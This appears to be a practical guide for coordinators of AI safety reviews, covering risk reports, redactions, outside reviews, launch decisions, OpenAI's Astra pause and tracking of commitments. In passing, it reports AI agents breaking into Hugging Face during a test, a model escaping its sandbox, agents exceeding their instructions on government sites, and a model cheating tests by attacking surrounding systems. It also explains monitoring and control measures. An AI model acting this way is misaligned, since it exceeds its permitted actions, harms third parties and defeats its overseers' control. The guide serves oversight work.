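> An uplift trial found no statistically significant benefit from Model K, and the estimated effect was below our alarm level. Our biology experts judge that the model has not crossed the threshold.

Both sentences could be accurate. "No statistically significant benefit" means only that the interval includes zero, but an executive will probably read it as "no benefit". Nor could the executive tell that the interval also includes the alarm level, or whether the experts agreed. A more honest paragraph would be longer:

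> In our trial, 9 of 20 novices finished the task with Model K, compared with 5 of 20 using internet search. Our best estimate is a gain of 20 percentage points, below the alarm level of 30, but the trial was too small to exclude a gain of up to 49. The testers used an early version of the model, and the release version does better on our quick biology tests. Three of our four biologists think the model is below the threshold, and one thinks it is above. We recommend releasing it only with the strictest classifiers on. A trial with 75 people in each group would take five more weeks and narrow the uncertainty to about 15 points either way.

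The second version lets the executives choose between waiting five weeks, releasing with the classifiers, and asking the dissenting biologist to explain. The same formula gives the size of the larger trial, since an interval about half as wide needs nearly four times as many people. The coordinator does not have to do this calculation, but should ask the testers for the range whenever a draft gives only a single number or the word "significant".

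In Anthropic's August Risk Report, the public summary lost some of the doubt in the private version. Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, though less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording agreed with its central estimate, but the threshold for automated research depends on a doubling, so the public got a plain no on a question the company privately thought was close.

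### Redaction and publication

Anthropic has three versions of each Risk Report: the full text, which at least 200 employees receive, one with minimal redactions for staff with regular clearance, and one for the public. Late corrections have to go into all three. Under the RSP, Anthropic can cut material for reasons that include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. It discloses each cut in the public version and tries to give a brief reason, so the coordinator needs a log of who asked for each cut and why.

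The RSP also treats a report as significantly redacted if the cuts leave out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the RSO, the Board and the LTBT can each declare a report significantly redacted. Anthropic also expects employees who have seen the unredacted text to speak up if they think a report is significantly redacted.

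Anthropic tried out independent checks on its redactions in its 2025 pilot sabotage risk report. It removed text that could directly help misuse, and commercially sensitive text where it thought the public benefit was too small to justify disclosure. It gave the removed passages to METR and to its internal stress-testing team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR had both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so its reviewers could see what the public version left out.

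The documents sometimes contain other organizations' sensitive information. Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude did not name the organizations whose websites were involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weak points in their systems. Outside organizations can take a while to answer, so before the text is final, the coordinator should start asking them what can be published.

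Publication also creates new work. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that its conclusion extended to future models within a specified scope. A claim like that requires someone to check each new model against the scope and tell the experts when one falls outside it.

### METR's review of the February 2026 report

In February, Anthropic published 45 pages on the risk of sabotage by its models and five on the risk from automated research. In May, METR published a review of the shorter chapter. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) accepted this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

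Many of METR's criticisms concerned a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its own earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no, which made the results look more reassuring than they were. Someone comparing the summary with the raw responses could have caught this error before publication.

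The other main criticism was of the argument itself. METR objected that Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully automate research, when AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, long before it automated all of it. By August, the risk from this partial automation was the central question.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the Risk Report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. So Anthropic was probably right, but readers could not have known that from the document. If executives get used to accepting correct conclusions on weak evidence, they will have little warning when a conclusion is wrong.

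Anthropic responded by planning changes to the public text. METR wrote a second review that took the expected changes into account, but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR recommended reading the original review, which covered the document as Anthropic first sent it. Coordinators therefore need to save the exact draft each reviewer saw, or nobody will be able to tell which criticisms the company has fixed.

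### METR's reviews of the August 2026 report

When METR reviewed the same chapter of the August report in November, it had access to far more material, including the private version. It found that the risk was low and that the models might already have crossed the threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, so a company should expect to cross it before the danger arrives.

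In its companion assessment, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). That range is too wide to determine whether the true figure is above or below 2. The decision therefore depends on whether a company should act once its best estimate reaches the threshold or as soon as it can no longer rule out having reached it. Anthropic's definition refers to what the company "determines" and sets no level of confidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than its review and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already.

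Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It also accepted the companion assessment. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, had written to the company about it. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including its uncertain estimate that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

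When Byrne also asked about the redactions, White replied that the missing material could help other AI developers move faster, declined to give it to the committee, and conceded that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic described this as a trade-off it was still assessing. The terms allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take METR's word for what the hidden evidence implies, but they can see roughly how much is hidden. A coordinator who negotiates an outside review should get at least these disclosure rights into the agreement.

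### The Claude model's review

Anthropic also had an instance of Claude Mythos 5, one of its own models, review the August chapter on misaligned AI. Anthropic gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic published it in the Risk Report.

The model called the chapter candid and largely faithful, but The Next Web describes three criticisms it made. It found one section more reassuring than the full record supported. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Those tests are weaker evidence, since a model may do well on a test it has already seen. Anthropic had also fully redacted an incident that the model considered among the most informative about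 alignment, and the model argued that the company could have published an abstract version.

The model disclosed an obvious conflict of interest at the start of its review. It was a Claude model assessing Anthropic's case that Claude models were safe, and Mythos 5 was one of the two models on which the chapter concentrated. If it had hidden goals of the kind the chapter was meant to rule out, its review would be unreliable too. Under the RSP, an outside reviewer must have incentives to be candid and no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. No Anthropic model could meet the spirit of those rules. In the same policy, Anthropic recommends that companies apply very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind their risk assessments, because those systems might manipulate that research.

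The model's review still had some value because its criticisms concern specific records, and staff can check whether a mechanism failed or a test leaked. An outsider has little reason to rely on its general approval. The human reviewers of the same chapter, Jurkovic and colleagues, were independent, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, so they had to examine the argument without comparing it with the company's files. They made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and did not change their conclusions.

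Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair and said that, given more time, addressing the first two in more detail would have been worthwhile. A review that takes 24 minutes could have run weeks earlier on an incomplete draft, when the drafters still had time to act on it.

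## The launch review and who decides

Once the documents are ready, they go to the people who can approve the launch. A coordinator has to know who those people are, who advises them and who can overrule them.

### Decision rights at each company

| Company | Who decides | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the RSO | The Board and the LTBT hear afterwards, but must approve a decision that leans heavily on comparison with rivals |
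| OpenAI | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The SAG advises, a Board committee oversees, and the Board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | One or more governance councils | One of the councils belongs to Google as a whole |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO promptly share their decision on a Risk Report with the Board and the LTBT, so the Board usually learns of a decision after executives have made it. Risk Reports come out every few months and most launches fall between them, so the RSO has a separate duty to approve relevant deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. The RSO also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. A coordinator who watches only the launch calendar could therefore miss a deal that commits the company to running a model where its usual protections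 don't apply.

The Board and the LTBT must explicitly approve a Risk Report when marginal risk analysis is a major factor in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the risk that one company's models add to what other companies' models already pose. For example, a company might argue that its model hardly increases the risk of cyberattacks because attackers can already use a rival's. This argument gets easier to make as rivals get more careless, which is a good reason to require approval from people outside management.

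Anthropic does not define "a major role", and the RSO makes the judgement calls in interpreting the policy. The RSO may therefore have to decide whether the RSO's own decision needs the Board's approval. A coordinator can mark every passage in the draft that compares Anthropic with its rivals and ask the experts whether they would reach the same conclusion without it. If not, the Board and the LTBT need the report well before the publication date.

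Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the SAG advises OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair for one-year terms, which it can renew. It can accept a risk that the SAG advised against, and it can decide without the SAG, since OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The Board is the formal check on the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the Board can reverse a decision or order a different course. It is less clear who now prepares the SAG's evidence. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

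OpenAI can also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic requires its overseers' approval to lower its requirements for this reason, while OpenAI relies on conditions that outsiders can partly check.

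Some launches also fall under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but uses legal thresholds for computing power, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The coordinator has to check these launches against both.

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve the response plan for a model that has reached an alert threshold, an early-warning level in its tests. The examples given are Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council, joined by "and/or". Because the framework does not specify which council decides, the coordinator has to find out for each model.

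A coordinator at Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or xAI needs the same answers before the first launch, including whether the rules cover internal use. Job titles don't reliably show who does what, since one person may write and enforce the policy, as at Amazon.

### How a review runs

Companies publish more about who decides on a launch than about how the review meeting works. The steps below combine OpenAI's rules with ordinary project practice. They continue the example of the invented Model K, whose uplift trial was too small to be conclusive. One biologist, unlike the others, thought the model was past the threshold.

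The coordinator first checks that the review can start. At OpenAI, every covered model has to go through automated tests before deployment. For Model K, the entry conditions might be quick biology tests on the release version, evidence on the safeguards for each planned channel, and a named owner for every open row in the risk table. If any of these is missing, the coordinator either postpones the meeting or gets the decision-makers to agree in writing to go ahead without it. Without that record, people will later remember the review as complete.

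Most reviews start with some work unfinished. Whether an open item should block the release depends largely on whether the company could fix the problem afterwards. If Model K runs only on the company's servers, engineers can tighten a classifier the same afternoon. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy that later fixes won't reach. The company could therefore finish testing its classifiers for minor misuse after a hosted release, but it should finish those tests before publishing weights. A known way around the safeguards on weapons questions should block both kinds of release, because one successful misuse before the fix could cause irreversible harm.

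At the meeting, the decision-makers can approve Model K as planned, approve it with conditions such as the strictest classifiers, wait five weeks for more evidence from the larger trial, or refuse the release in its present form. OpenAI's SAG has similar choices when it assesses safeguards. It can recommend deployment, request further tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different kind of release. OpenAI wants the SAG's proposals to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk, so the SAG will probably propose conditions more often than it opposes a release.

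A condition such as "continue to monitor biology risk" is useless because nobody can fail it. Useful conditions for Model K might look like this:

| Condition | Owner | Due | Evidence | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest biology classifiers on every channel | Safeguards lead | Before release | The classifier blocks test requests on each channel | No release on that channel |
| Uplift trial with 150 people | Head of biology testing | Five weeks after approval | Full results, including the range | If the gain reaches the 30-point alarm level, only approved users get detailed biology answers |
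| Written answer to the dissenting biologist | Policy owner | Three days before release | The biologist's reply | The decision-makers meet again |

One person owns each condition, because a team can miss a deadline without any one person being responsible. The last column, the consequence, matters most because customers will depend on the model after release, and restricting it will be much harder to argue for than it was in the meeting. Agreeing on the consequence beforehand ties the trial result to a known action. If a date passes without the evidence, the coordinator takes the condition back to the decision-makers rather than extending the deadline alone.

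The record should include the outcome, the reasons and any dissent. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. Under the framework's fast track for urgent cases, such as a sudden change in what the company understands about a model's safety, the SAG's chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership.

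OpenAI's Astra model went through three of the four outcomes in less than eight weeks.

### Astra: the finding and the pause

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Astra, still in development, was not involved in the incident.

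OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks and covered some of Astra's training.

Tests of Astra itself then raised a separate concern. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reported that the company had concluded the night before, from several days of internal tests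 and from expert judgement, that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. No earlier OpenAI model had gone beyond the High level.

At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard. In April 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

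OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model without stopping it completely. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. It also planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organizations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House it would delay the release.

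Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra tasks were still paused, as was OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company checked its research workloads one at a time to determine whether each could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed more changes. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. This process takes a lot of coordination, because somebody has to keep the list of stopped tasks, know what each still needs and confirm that those needs have been met.

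The partial pause was arguably consistent with the framework. The framework's instruction to halt applies to a model at the Critical level, and in August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. A broader rule requires extra safeguards during the development of models that OpenAI expects to become Critical. But the pause overlapped with the Hugging Face response, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the framework caused. OpenAI probably would have stopped some of this training without the framework.

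### Astra: the designation and the conditions of release

OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on August 28. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. It also judged in that post that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

The evidence of the model's ability was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the computer, and it gained full control of a well-defended operating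 system from an ordinary user account. The Critical definition refers to "many" such systems, so OpenAI either read it cautiously or had further unpublished results.

The evidence on safeguards covered two dangers, that attackers might use Astra and that Astra might attack something without being told to. When testers tried to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate classifiers and monitoring to catch the rest. To test for the second danger, OpenAI rebuilt the hardest ExploitGym tasks so that a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, as its agents had done in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs with the production safeguards off, and Astra never did. That is good evidence that OpenAI had corrected the known failure, but weaker evidence about failures it had not yet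 seen.

OpenAI released Astra with conditions. Only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first, followed by defenders in an access program called Daybreak Blue. Monitors would check the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looked unauthorized. In ChatGPT, the user might then have to review the action, while a task running through the API would stop. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledged a downside for agencies and businesses that wanted the model's help fixing their own weaknesses.

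On September 1, OpenAI's own testers were still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards, and the company was still holding back some smaller training runs. It left the full results for the system card at launch.

OpenAI formally found that Astra was Critical at the same time as it found the safeguards adequate, so its rule to halt development never applied. A company can always avoid a halt this way by delaying the designation until the safeguards are ready. OpenAI did slow down while it investigated, so the timing probably did little harm here. Still, a coordinator should record both the date when the evidence first pointed to a threshold and the date of the formal finding.

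None of OpenAI's three posts mentions the SAG or names the person who approved the restart or the release, so readers can't tell whether leadership followed the SAG's advice.

### The standard for resuming

Critics have objected that the rule for Critical models is circular. OpenAI must halt until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it alone decides what counts as adequate, and it did not publish the standard before applying it. Outsiders could check that the work had stopped and restarted, but not whether Astra had met a standard that OpenAI had set in advance.

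OpenAI had faced the same kind of decision earlier that summer. On July 20 it disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model got around its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI tested new monitoring by replaying cases of the model misbehaving. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, but it did not publish how many misses it would have tolerated.

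OpenAI probably has numerical thresholds for at least some safeguards, because its Preparedness Framework requires staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. OpenAI published Astra's 91.5% refusal rate without saying what rate it had required. If the threshold was 90%, Astra passed narrowly, and if OpenAI chose the threshold after seeing the result, the threshold did not constrain the decision.

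OpenAI could have published the bar on August 7 and explained any later change, although there is a case for leaving the standard flexible. Nobody had secured a model at this level before, and a number chosen in 2025 might have measured the wrong thing. The same problem had already come up at the lower High level, where *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, found it very unclear how much assurance would suffice.

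OpenAI came closest to replying on September 28, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation to start or continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wants this documentation to eventually amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though it called this an aspiration.

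*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review process in OpenAI's training safety guidelines. A member of another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the safety argument for a training run and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior reviewers, including a head of research or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then assess the argument, and each of them can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee can see the documents. Staff must have a plan ready to pause every affected run if they discover a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security hole. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to change them.

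On paper, this lets the head of safety alone stop a training run, while the SAG can only advise on a release. The guidelines also specify what a safety argument must cover but not how strong the evidence must be before a Critical model can proceed, so they address only part of the criticism.

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer, and within hours it paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Three days later, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model. Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. According to Beaumont (2026),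 in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The delay showed that OpenAI would hold back a finished model, in this case after its own researchers raised concerns, but the company again did not say what standard the model had to meet.

### Reviews before internal use

The July incidents happened inside OpenAI, with models that the public could not use, so a review just before release would have come too late. Companies have begun to add earlier reviews.

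OpenAI requires safeguards against a model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use if the model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, and throughout development if it reaches the Critical level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides safety work into three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. At release, it adds protection against misuse by large numbers of outside users.

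OpenAI makes some decisions about internal use in advance because they are too urgent for a meeting. Under the monitoring rules it announced in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's September guidelines made the pause automatic when nobody responds to a priority alert in time. Unresolved uncertainty therefore pauses the activity, whereas in a launch meeting it often becomes a condition of approval. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

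Anthropic relies more on reviewing decisions afterward. When a Risk Report covers an earlier decision to start using a model internally, Anthropic has to explain how it made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable given what it has since learned. The coordinator therefore needs a dated note of what the decision-makers knew at the time. Without one, a decision like the short review of Model 2 would be hard to reconstruct months later.

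Internal use also has no obvious launch day. It can begin when one researcher gets access to a new checkpoint, and within a week hundreds of agents may be using it. The simplest remedy is a system that blocks staff from running the model on internal code until someone has recorded an approval. Limits on who can use the model, and for what, can then work like the conditions of a public launch.

### Anthropic's decisions in November 2026

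On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Meeting the threshold did not necessarily require the delay.

Meeting the threshold did bring part of the RSP into play. For this level of ability, Anthropic lists several measures that it plans to take whatever its competitors do:

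- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- central logs of all critical AI development work, with AI searching them for threats
- systematic alignment assessments
- internal testing that finds jailbreaks better than its bug bounty participants can
- Risk Reports that cover all of this, with outside review

This list summarizes plans from elsewhere in the policy and its related documents, so the announcement did not create new tasks. Anthropic had already met the jailbreak goal in October. The announcement's clearest consequence is that the next Risk Report may trigger the RSP's requirement for a full outside review.

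Anthropic must delay development in only two situations, and both depend on what it knows about its competitors. The first is when it has built, or is about to build, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their protections. Clear evidence about several competitors' unreleased work would be very hard to get, so Anthropic could cross the threshold and never have to stop.

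The policy therefore did not require the delay, which was at the discretion of the chief executive and the RSO. Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons and said that no incident had prompted it. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has stated in the RSP that it may pause even when neither situation applies, and it says it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer.

OpenAI's August pause began with an incident and a finding under its framework, and it ended when OpenAI judged its new controls adequate. Anthropic's training delay had no such trigger but came with an approximate end date. A date is easier to plan around, but it does not specify what must be true before training starts. Amodei tied the accompanying pause on general releases of new frontier models to better misuse filters but gave no date. To manage these decisions, a coordinator would need a list of the security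 and alignment work that must be finished before pretraining begins, and a date for decision-makers to review the filters again.

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. This gives testers time with a model before it can help build its successor. A coordinator could schedule the alignment tests and the approval meeting during the wait, and would need to agree beforehand on who can extend it if the tests go badly.

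## Tracking commitments and changes to them

AI companies make safety promises in policies, web pages, system cards, securities filings and their executives' essays. The coordinator collects them in a commitments tracker, with one entry per promise. When the company rewrites a policy or drops a goal, the coordinator has to update the tracker while keeping a record of what the company said before.

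### Turning a sentence into an entry

Each entry in the commitment log needs the exact wording of the promise, its source, the trigger that makes it apply, an owner, a due date, the evidence that would show it was completed, and a status. The exact wording matters because summaries lose qualifiers. If someone records a promise to commission an annual review as just "annual review", nobody will know a year later whether hiring the reviewer was enough.

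A paragraph of a policy can contain several promises. In one paragraph of the RSP, Anthropic commits to investigate staff reports of possible noncompliance promptly, correct any problem it confirms, document its findings, update the Board every quarter, notify the Board promptly of confirmed cases with a material safety risk, and protect the people who report. Each commitment needs its own entry because each has a different trigger. Anthropic says that it "may" tell the public about serious cases. This is optional, so it has no due date, but the coordinator should still record who decided whether to do it.

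The four entries below use wording from version 3.4 of the RSP and from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on October 19. Anthropic rarely names an owner or the evidence it would accept, so the owner and evidence rows are suggestions.

| Field | Board updates | Compliance review | Policy proposal | Pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "We will provide quarterly updates to the Board regarding reports of potential noncompliance" | "On approximately an annual basis, we will commission a third-party review" | "We will develop and publish a policy proposal" | "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" |
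| Source | RSP 3.4, governance section | RSP 3.4, governance section | Roadmap | RSP 3.4, Appendix A |
| Trigger | End of each quarter | About a year since the last review | None, as the date is fixed | None stated |
| Owner | General counsel | Head of compliance | Head of policy | Chief executive and RSO |
| Due | December 31, by calendar quarter | The RSO must set a date | December 15, 2026 | None |
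| Evidence | The update in the Board's papers | The signed contract, then the finished review | The published proposal | A dated note each time leaders weigh a pause |
| Status on December 5 | Recurring | Recurring, needs a date | Due in 10 days | Standing, can never be done |

The Board update is the easiest to track, though Anthropic does not specify what happens in a quarter without any reports. A one-line update is safer than none, because a missing update could also mean that somebody forgot.

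The coordinator needs the RSO to decide when the compliance review is due and whether signing a contract counts as completing it, since Anthropic promises only to commission the review. A year from the start of version 3.0 is February 24, 2027, but an earlier review under the old policy might bring that date forward. The reviewers check whether staff followed the main procedures, so even a clean result would not show that Anthropic's risk analysis was right.

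Anthropic specifies that its policy proposal on embedded evaluators must cover how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators, how to fund them, what they need to see and how to protect their independence, so a short statement of support would not be enough. Another policy goal, due on January 15, 2027, is even easier to grade. Anthropic will either publish a proposal on managing the speed of AI development or explain why it decided not to, so it can meet the goal even if it abandons the idea.

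The pausing promise is too vague to mark as complete. No event triggers it, and nobody can see how strongly an executive considered a pause. Amodei's delay of pretraining shows that Anthropic's leaders have acted in its spirit at least once, but the promise applies again to the next model. A coordinator can add a question to every launch memo asking whether the decision-makers considered a pause and why they decided as they did. The coordinator should keep the original sentence next to that question in the tracker, so that nobody later mistakes the question for the company's promise.

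Adding a date can make some vague promises specific. Zinner reports that Anthropic said in its November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it planned to publish more "soon" on trends in AI acceleration. The coordinator can ask the team what "soon" means and record the answer as an internal target.

### How much of the wording can be checked

Vague wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on behalf of SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management. It used 65 criteria derived from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A framework got 0% if it did not mention a subject, 25% if it addressed the subject partially and with little detail, and 75% if it addressed the subject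 well with minor gaps.

The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them and governing the process. One or two people scored each framework, and two others then checked the scores for consistency. Discretionary phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
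|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% |

The bottom row shows a hypothetical company that copies the best existing wording on every subject. It would score three times the median, so companies could improve a lot without inventing anything. The gap is widest in governance, which includes much of the coordinator's work. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

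A company can score low even if its promises are easy to track, because a framework also loses points for leaving a subject out, which creates no entry at all. The benchmark was deliberately demanding, and the researchers graded the text without checking what companies did, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one with a thin document. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of the RSP, before the rewrite.

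Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies accountable. A coordinator has an advantage over an outsider because they can ask the person who wrote "as appropriate" what they meant by it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic promises a good argument for safety and also decides whether the argument is good. He reads the rewritten policy as leaving almost no meaningful commitments about model releases. Many procedural promises remain, and a tracker can show whether Anthropic published a Risk Report on time, but it will not flag a report because its argument is weak.

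### Law, firm commitment or public goal

The tracker should also record how binding each item is, because that determines how the coordinator handles a delay. If a legal duty will be late, the coordinator goes to the lawyers immediately, because the company can't extend the deadline itself and a regulator may fine it. If a firm commitment in the RSP will be late, the coordinator reports the problem to the RSO and records a deviation if Anthropic misses the date. Staff have to follow the commitment until the Board approves a change. If a Roadmap goal will be late, Anthropic can move the date, but it has promised to report publicly on whether it meets its goals.

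The verb usually shows how firm a company's commitment is. "We will" is firm, while "we aim to" and "we expect to" leave room for failure. Anthropic uses all three in the RSP, so a coordinator has to classify each commitment separately.

Some firm commitments depend on what other companies do. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor is using a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at comparable or lower cost, it promises to make a significant effort to match that protection. Someone therefore has to read competitors' system cards and frameworks, or the trigger could be met without anyone at Anthropic noticing.

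California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) complicates this classification. Stelling and colleagues report that it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A voluntary promise could therefore become enforceable if it appears in the document the company uses to comply with the law.

### Legal duties and the documents written for them

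Three sets of rules matter most to the large American developers.

| Rules | Dates | Main duties to track | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; review it every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days; publish a transparency report with each new frontier model; send the state regular summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation |
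| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, to take effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Give the EU's AI Office a framework and a safety report on each covered model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

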